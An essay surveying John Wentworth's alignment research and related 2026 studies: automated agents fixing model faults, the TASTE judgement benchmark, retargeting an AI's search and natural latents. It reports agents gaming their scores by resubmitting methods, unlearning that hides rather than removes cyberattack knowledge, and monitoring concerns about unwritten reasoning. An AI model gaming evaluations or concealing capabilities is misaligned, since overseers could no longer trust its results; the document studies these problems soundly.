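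To account for this, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes that AI systems first do a great deal of research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. People would then use the results to automate the more conceptual work safely. Whether this succeeds depends on how much of alignment research can be checked in these ways and how much that part helps with the rest.

### Two tests from 2026

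The checkable part has gone well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, giving in to users' mistaken beliefs and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and receive a score. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

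(new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result).

A model that goes from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero unless it improved every one. They threw out methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they hid the test questions from the agents.

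For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the result on another benchmark that they had not been told about. Methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience of these faults had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' scores was the best of about 150 attempts. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results. Agents were caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to try for a luckier score.

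This is successful outsourcing, since the people set a task and could tell from the benchmarks that the agents had done it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people can judge an AI's research by reading it. If anything, it suggests that even experts are poor at predicting which methods will work. For three of the seven faults, no human idea improved every benchmark without damaging the model's general abilities.

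The client also still had to understand each fault well enough to measure it in several ways, because when the agents worked towards a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalize. Chen and colleagues say that unknown and rare faults, the problems Wentworth worries about most, could defeat their approach because the agents would have no score to improve.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested judgement where no such score exists. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety experiments and asked ten safety researchers to rate them. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their ratings. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the other pair of researchers 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. After the discussions, the figure was 49% across all judgements and 68%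 for the fewer than a fifth in which the researcher felt strongly confident.

The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' ratings agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and the other models scored no better than chance. Baig and colleagues thought future models could close the gap. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark three months later in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026). Newer models still scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score within ten percentage points of 50%, so small differences between models mean little.

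A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected in the comments that the models could not discuss their judgements, although the people had done better than chance only after discussion. One of the researchers agreed that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked. Fable 5 also tended to prefer whichever proposal best answered the question that had prompted it, even though the instructions warned against this. That habit would make it little help to someone who asks the wrong question. On pairs written for different questions, it reached 69%.

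The human results matter more for Wentworth's argument. Suppose each pair has a right answer and two researchers, each right with probability p, make their mistakes independently. They agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²,

and agreement of 53% then means that each is right only about 62% of the time. These were experienced people judging ordinary experiments, not plans for controlling a superintelligence. On the other hand, they spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and finished research comes with results that a reader can examine. Nobody carried out the proposed experiments either, so the confident researchers may have agreed on the wrong choices. The study shows that quick expert judgement of research ideas is unreliable, which supports Wentworth, but it doesn't test whether careful people can check a completed piece of work.

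### Searching where the light is

In December 2024 Wentworth shifted his focus from alignment proposals to the researchers making them. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he subtitled a postmortem, he wrote that his hope of the field finding a good paradigm was basically dead. In 2021 he had expected it to find one within about five years. He compared most alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. By "streetlighting" he meant working on problems because they are easy, rather than on the problems that will decide whether humanity survives.

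He assumed that most of the field does this and set out to explain why. To support that assumption, he referred readers to his "Why Not Just..." posts and to an essay by Nate Soares of MIRI on how various plans miss the hard parts of alignment, so the charge is only as strong as those earlier arguments. He apologized for being unfair to the researchers whose thoughts he was guessing at. In 2025 he similarly criticized AI control research, which tries to prevent harm from models that may be misaligned.

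His main explanation is selection. In his example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, each spend a few months on a problem. Alice tries to find a way to make a model report what it really knows, even when its answers would fool people. She learns why this is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on having AIs debate each other and produces some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth grants that Bob's problem could be the right one, but Bob would have stayed in the field even if it were the wrong one. He thinks something similar happens inside companies, where a chief executive who wants to build AGI first will adopt whichever safety thinker's ideas seem to allow it.

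A third researcher, Carol, works on the same problem as Alice. She realizes that an AI that tampers with its sensors could make some problems undetectable, and briefly wonders how to manage without trusting the sensors at all. She can't see where to begin, so she goes back to something easier and finds a reason afterwards, for example that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth believes that someone like Carol will promptly find another reason if argued out of the first. This makes his account hard to test, because a researcher with a good reason to start on the easier problem would behave the same way.

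He blamed recruitment above all. He believed most newcomers were typical science and engineering students who arrived through university clubs connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible. He thought progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a physics postdoc, though not the qualification, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. At ILIAD, a theory conference, he had met people who could see ways to begin on these problems, and he wanted such people to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

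The replies were divided, even among people associated with ILIAD. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel defended mainstream work and complained that Wentworth made too little effort to understand what he was criticizing. A LessWrong reviewer wrote that Wentworth was wrong about the technical backgrounds of researchers at MATS, a training programme for newcomers to the field. The reviewer also repeated commenter Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. If so, a lot of weak alignment research is normal and need not prevent progress.

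The same reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritization, because people should work on problems they can solve. This is the premise about tractability that his argument of August 2022 also needed. But the agents built by Chen and colleagues weaken this defence for work on measurable faults. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150. If agents can reduce such faults this cheaply, people have less reason to spend their own time on them and more reason to work out what the benchmarks miss. That conclusion doesn't require Wentworth's view that the easier work was useless.

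Another reviewer found much of the postmortem insightful, including the account of people like Carol. But the reviewer thought it was a mistake to define the field by one big problem that everyone must attack directly, because researchers with good judgement can also do excellent work by following their curiosity towards a deeper scientific understanding.

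## 2022 to 2026: Redirecting an AI's internal search, and the theory of natural abstractions

In August 2022 Wentworth described how a theory of abstraction could help align an AI. People who proposed complicated training schemes often said that the schemes would work better with good interpretability tools. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he argued that developers with such tools could skip the schemes and edit the AI's goal directly, which he called "Just Retarget the Search".

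The plan needs two assumptions. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which would mean that the AI's own concepts are close enough to human ones to express what people want. The other is that training produces a retargetable search, a general problem-solving process that works for many different goals, as a satnav finds a route to whatever address the driver enters. Developers would then take three steps:

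1. Find the AI's internal concept for the chosen target, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewire the search to pursue that concept.

This would remove the inner alignment problem, because developers would set the goal themselves instead of relying on whichever one training produced. They would still have to choose the right goal, so outer alignment would remain unsolved. Wentworth therefore did not think the plan was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be fatal. He also expected that developers would have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, while it was still forming, so that a misaligned system never had time to emerge.

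Retargeting fitted a change in his plan. In 2021 he had wanted an AI that learns human values and optimizes for them. By *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he thought researchers should find out by experiment which targets an AI's concepts can express. Possible targets included human values, the user's intention and corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown. He gave a 40% chance that within one or two years the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks. His daily work stayed much the same, because he expected all these targets to require a theory of abstraction.

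### Shortcuts that fit only one goal

Rohin Shah doubted that capable systems would contain a retargetable search. He argued that a model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of its skill lies in the process that generated those plans, and changing how it chooses among them may have little effect.

Wentworth replied that searching rarely means trying everything. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, always extends the partial route with the lowest total of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. Shah answered that anyone redirecting A* would have to change the estimate as well as the goal. He expected a powerful AI's estimates to be highly specific to its goal.

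But a system can often derive such estimates by dropping a constraint. Suppose the exit of a maze is three squares east and four squares north. Ignoring the walls, the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is quick to calculate and never more than the real distance. If someone moves the exit, the same method gives a new estimate. Wentworth expected trained systems to contain general methods like this one, along with shortcuts that work in a particular environment whatever the goal is.

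Shah then described two possible designs. In one, the whole AI is a search for a single fixed goal, and training would strongly favor filling it with shortcuts for that goal. In the other, the AI calls a search routine on many sub-problems. Wentworth had meant something like the second, and Shah asked what there would be to retarget if the routine's goal kept changing.

Wentworth answered that developers should redirect only the outermost search. For example, an AI organizing a conference might search for a venue and, as part of that, look up train times. Developers would replace only the goal "organize a conference" and let the smaller goals keep changing. Shah accepted that a trained system could be structured this way and saw no strong reason for the plan to fail if it were. But he expected real systems to rely less on search and to be more closely tuned to what they were trained on.

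Another commenter cited Stockfish, a chess program whose shortcuts estimate which side will win. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible could reuse its search but would have to replace those shortcuts. A retargeted AI might therefore work but lose to competitors that nobody had retargeted. Other readers replied that an AI as specialized as Stockfish is not the general kind that people fear, and that a somewhat inefficient AI would be good enough if developers could retarget all the dangerous ones.

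### Whether a person could be redirected

Shah also expected that someone who could read and edit an adult's brain could not easily redirect that person's search. Wentworth expected it to work, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. He listed jobs a colleague had taken on over a couple of years, including housing 13 people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas and moderating online debates. He argued that anyone who can do all of that has a search process that accepts new goals.

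The list is good evidence about tasks. But the colleague presumably took on these tasks to serve longer-term aims, and the plan would have to replace those aims.

A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* made a similar distinction. Editing someone to work on a mathematical problem for ten minutes might one day be possible, because people already take up puzzles for no deep reason. The commenter thought long-term values are different because they are spread across a person's habits, principles and relationships, with no single place to write a new goal. Someone edited to spend 50 years on a desert island working on one problem would eventually wonder why. An edit that stopped them wondering would probably also damage their ability to ask which special cases or related problems are worth studying, which they need to solve the problem.

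Another reader pointed out that people can plan for goals they do not have. Someone who asks "what would I do if I wanted this?" comes up with plans not much worse than their usual ones. An edit that kept a mind in that hypothetical state would therefore redirect a lot of its ability. After a few hours' thought, the sceptic became somewhat more hopeful about well-defined research problems. Human values still seemed harder to the sceptic, because an AI would have to keep them however much it later changed.

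Researchers can already change a model's behaviour by editing its internals, but replacing its goal is harder. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they add to the output. Steering with these neurons worked about as well as steering with methods that require training. Comparing each neuron before and after further training also helped an auditor discover behaviours that the training had hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had been through "unlearning" methods, meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An attempt to retarget a search could fail in the same way if the AI behaved as though it had the new goal but kept the old one.

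### Choosing the units

Researchers have to find both the concept and the search before they can edit them, which requires knowing which parts of a network count as units. Polysemantic neurons, which appear to respond to several unrelated things, had long troubled researchers. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to pictures of cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth suggested that researchers see such neurons when they have picked the wrong units. They had tried single neurons, directions in a network's activity and components of its weight matrices, all of which are easy to measure. His slogan was "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", where an ontology is the set of concepts a mind or theory uses to divide up the world.

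He illustrated this with a company in which one team piles up rocks and another tests widgets. The manager decides the teams need to consult each other only about office space. The widget team then proposes removing all the rocks, and the manager approves because this needs no office space. The manager had divided the work in a convenient way that did not match the problem. Similarly, someone who models a neural network as a decision tree may need an enormous tree, and wrongly conclude that the network is too complicated to understand.

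Wentworth also wanted concepts that stay reliable when someone is trying to defeat them. Suppose engineers design a device so that its stray radio signal has zero correlation with a secret number it stores. If the number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1 and the signal is its square, the correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper can still tell whether the number is 0. If the engineers require zero mutual information instead, even the cleverest eavesdropper can learn nothing about the number from the signal. He hoped to find equally robust definitions for alignment.

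Recent work suggests that neurons were better units of analysis than most researchers had thought. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) challenged the standard explanation that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they run out of neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, retrained an old image model with ordinary improvements to its design. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data.

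Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many odd combinations came from a neuron's job expanding during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

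A neuron can also seem to respond to unrelated concepts when researchers examine only its inputs. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the Gospels, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to answer "John". Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

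These results support Wentworth's view that much of the apparent mess in networks came from how people looked at them. But they count against his example, since he thought neurons were among the units researchers had chosen for convenience. Retargeting also requires that a label that fits a neuron on ordinary text still fit in an unfamiliar situation, and these results don't show whether it would.

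Even if each neuron is readable, there may be too many to follow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model handling each token, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

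The field has not converged on decoding networks, as Wentworth hoped in 2022 that it would. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at fully decomposing networks into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reported that its priorities have shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down, so developers need other ways to monitor them.

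### Natural latents

Wentworth wants a mathematical test for good units, so that nobody has to guess. An early step was his Telephone Theorem, named after the game in which people whisper a message along a line. Let X₀ be the state of something at the start, and let each later state depend only on the one before it. The information that later states carry about X₀ can then only fall or stay the same:

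I(X₀; X₁) ≥ I(X₀; X₂) ≥ I(X₀; X₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

The amount of information cannot fall below zero, so it must level off, and whatever is left passes on almost unchanged. Information that travels far must therefore be approximately conserved, like the energy of the gas in a sealed box.

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell developed this into the idea of a natural latent. A latent is something an observer infers rather than sees directly, such as a temperature. Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. As Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define it, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

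- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). For someone who knows Λ, seeing one part gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε, where ε is small. H measures remaining uncertainty in bits, so either part alone is nearly enough to work out Λ.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and someone who does not know this flips it 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the rest. For anyone who knows the bias, the first half is no help in predicting the second, so mediation holds. Each half also gives an estimate of the bias with a typical error of

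√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02.

Rounded to the nearest tenth, the estimate of the bias from either half will nearly always be 0.7, so redundancy holds approximately. With only five flips in each half, the typical error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 5) ≈ 0.2. One half might contain three heads and the other five, giving estimates of 0.6 and 1.0. Mediation still holds but redundancy fails, so the bias is a natural latent of the long sequence but not of the short one.

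Their central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. The mediator must contain all the information X₁ and X₂ share, which includes anything that can be worked out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone.

The result still holds with small errors. Suppose the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails came up more often in the first. By their theorem, someone who knows only the bias has at most about 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip.

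To apply this to different minds, suppose Alice and Bob use different concepts to explain the same two things. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both people divide the observations into the same X₁ and X₂, assign them the same probabilities, and use latents that satisfy mediation. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. It has to be natural because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, and Alice's must be recoverable from either. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

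Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else, so the result could apply to a superintelligence that predicts the rest of the world far better than people do. But the result guarantees only that a translation exists. Bob's latent might contain much more than Alice's, and someone would still have to find hers inside it. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent at all. An exact one exists only if each part reveals some shared value and the parts are otherwise independent. It is not known whether human values correspond to a natural latent.

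### Objections to the theory

One commenter on the 2025 update thought that concepts such as love and humour may be natural for humans but less so for an AI with a different kind of mind. Yudkowsky had raised a similar objection in 2024. The commenter added that what people would come to value after more thought also depends on how their minds work, so copying their present concepts would not be enough. Another reader replied that a humanlike mind would make an AI more likely to have the right concepts but would not make it easier to point the AI's search at them.

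*Some thoughts on human abstractions* describes one difficulty with pointing an AI's search at a concept. A model trained on internet text has more reason to learn how people judge whether something is a tree than to learn what is actually a tree, because knowing how people judge helps it predict what they write. If developers retarget the search at people's judgments, a convincing fake will count as a tree, just as a convincing answer satisfies a rater in RLHF. *The pointer resolution problem* raises the possibility that the right concept exists but is too vague to aim at, because systems learn concepts only as precisely as their training requires.

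Other commenters on the 2025 update thought that the theory covers only toy cases. One compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, and guessed that 10,000 people in history had contributed as much to the subject. Another strongly disagreed with that guess and ranked Wentworth among the best philosophical writers on alignment, but doubted that the mathematics was useful. The second commenter objected that Wentworth had moved too quickly from a few examples to a general theory, and had treated very different things alike, such as a particular tree and the category "tree".

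Wentworth considers the theory unfinished. In the 2025 update, he described natural latents as a first foothold and wrote that one could reasonably call them the only rigorous one so far. They resolved what he considered the biggest weakness of his earlier mathematics, its poor handling of approximation.

### From theory to practice

The theory has been harder to use than to develop. In 2022 Wentworth and a colleague tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, and basically failed. In late 2023 he and Lorell began building an image editor that would let people change natural latents inside an image-generating network, for example to move one person's head without editing pixels.

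They took the easiest and crudest option at every step, hoping the project would either work or teach them something. After three or four months it had done neither, and in *The Plan − 2024 Update* (2024) Wentworth called it "a pretty major mistake". He had argued in 2021 that failed devices can show researchers what they have misunderstood, but this failure gave them little idea whether the theory or the shortcuts were at fault. They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, hoping to create a simulator that finds its own large-scale summaries, but had nothing notable to report by the end of 2024.

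By then Wentworth put the chance of a good outcome below 50%, mainly because he no longer expected the rest of the field to help much. He and Lorell estimated that they needed to become three or four times as productive to be on track. His median guess was that models like OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, would not lead to AI that improves itself. In that case he expected to have about ten years, probably with a slump in AI within the next year or so, though no slump followed. If he was wrong about the models, he expected to have only two or three years, and thought success would probably depend on handing much of the alignment research to AI.

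In December 2025 he and Lorell listed what a theory of abstraction still lacks, looking for where to make progress next. Natural latents may identify which variables belong in a high-level law, such as the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, but not the law that relates them. They don't give a way to fill in realistic small-scale detail from a large-scale summary. Wentworth also wanted to know why engineers and scientists so often describe systems with diagrams of parts joined by lines, and whether this format always works. A commenter doubted that it does, arguing that no readable diagram could explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C.

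They knew even less about how training stores the structure of the world in a network. Wentworth thought the answer would probably require singular learning theory, which relates what a model learns to the geometry of its possible errors. A commenter objected that the basic theory describes a learner that considers every possible solution, whereas real networks improve through small local changes. Training will practically never find a solution if 1,000 components must all be in place before any of them helps, but it may if the components help in groups of at most 50. Two minds could therefore fail to share the best concept for an environment because one of them had no gradual way to learn it.

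Other researchers are pursuing a related theory called condensation, which Sam Eisenstat introduced and Harwood explains in *Condensation* (2026). The theory starts from compression. If two measurements share information, recording the shared part once takes less space than recording both in full, and that shared part is a candidate for a concept.
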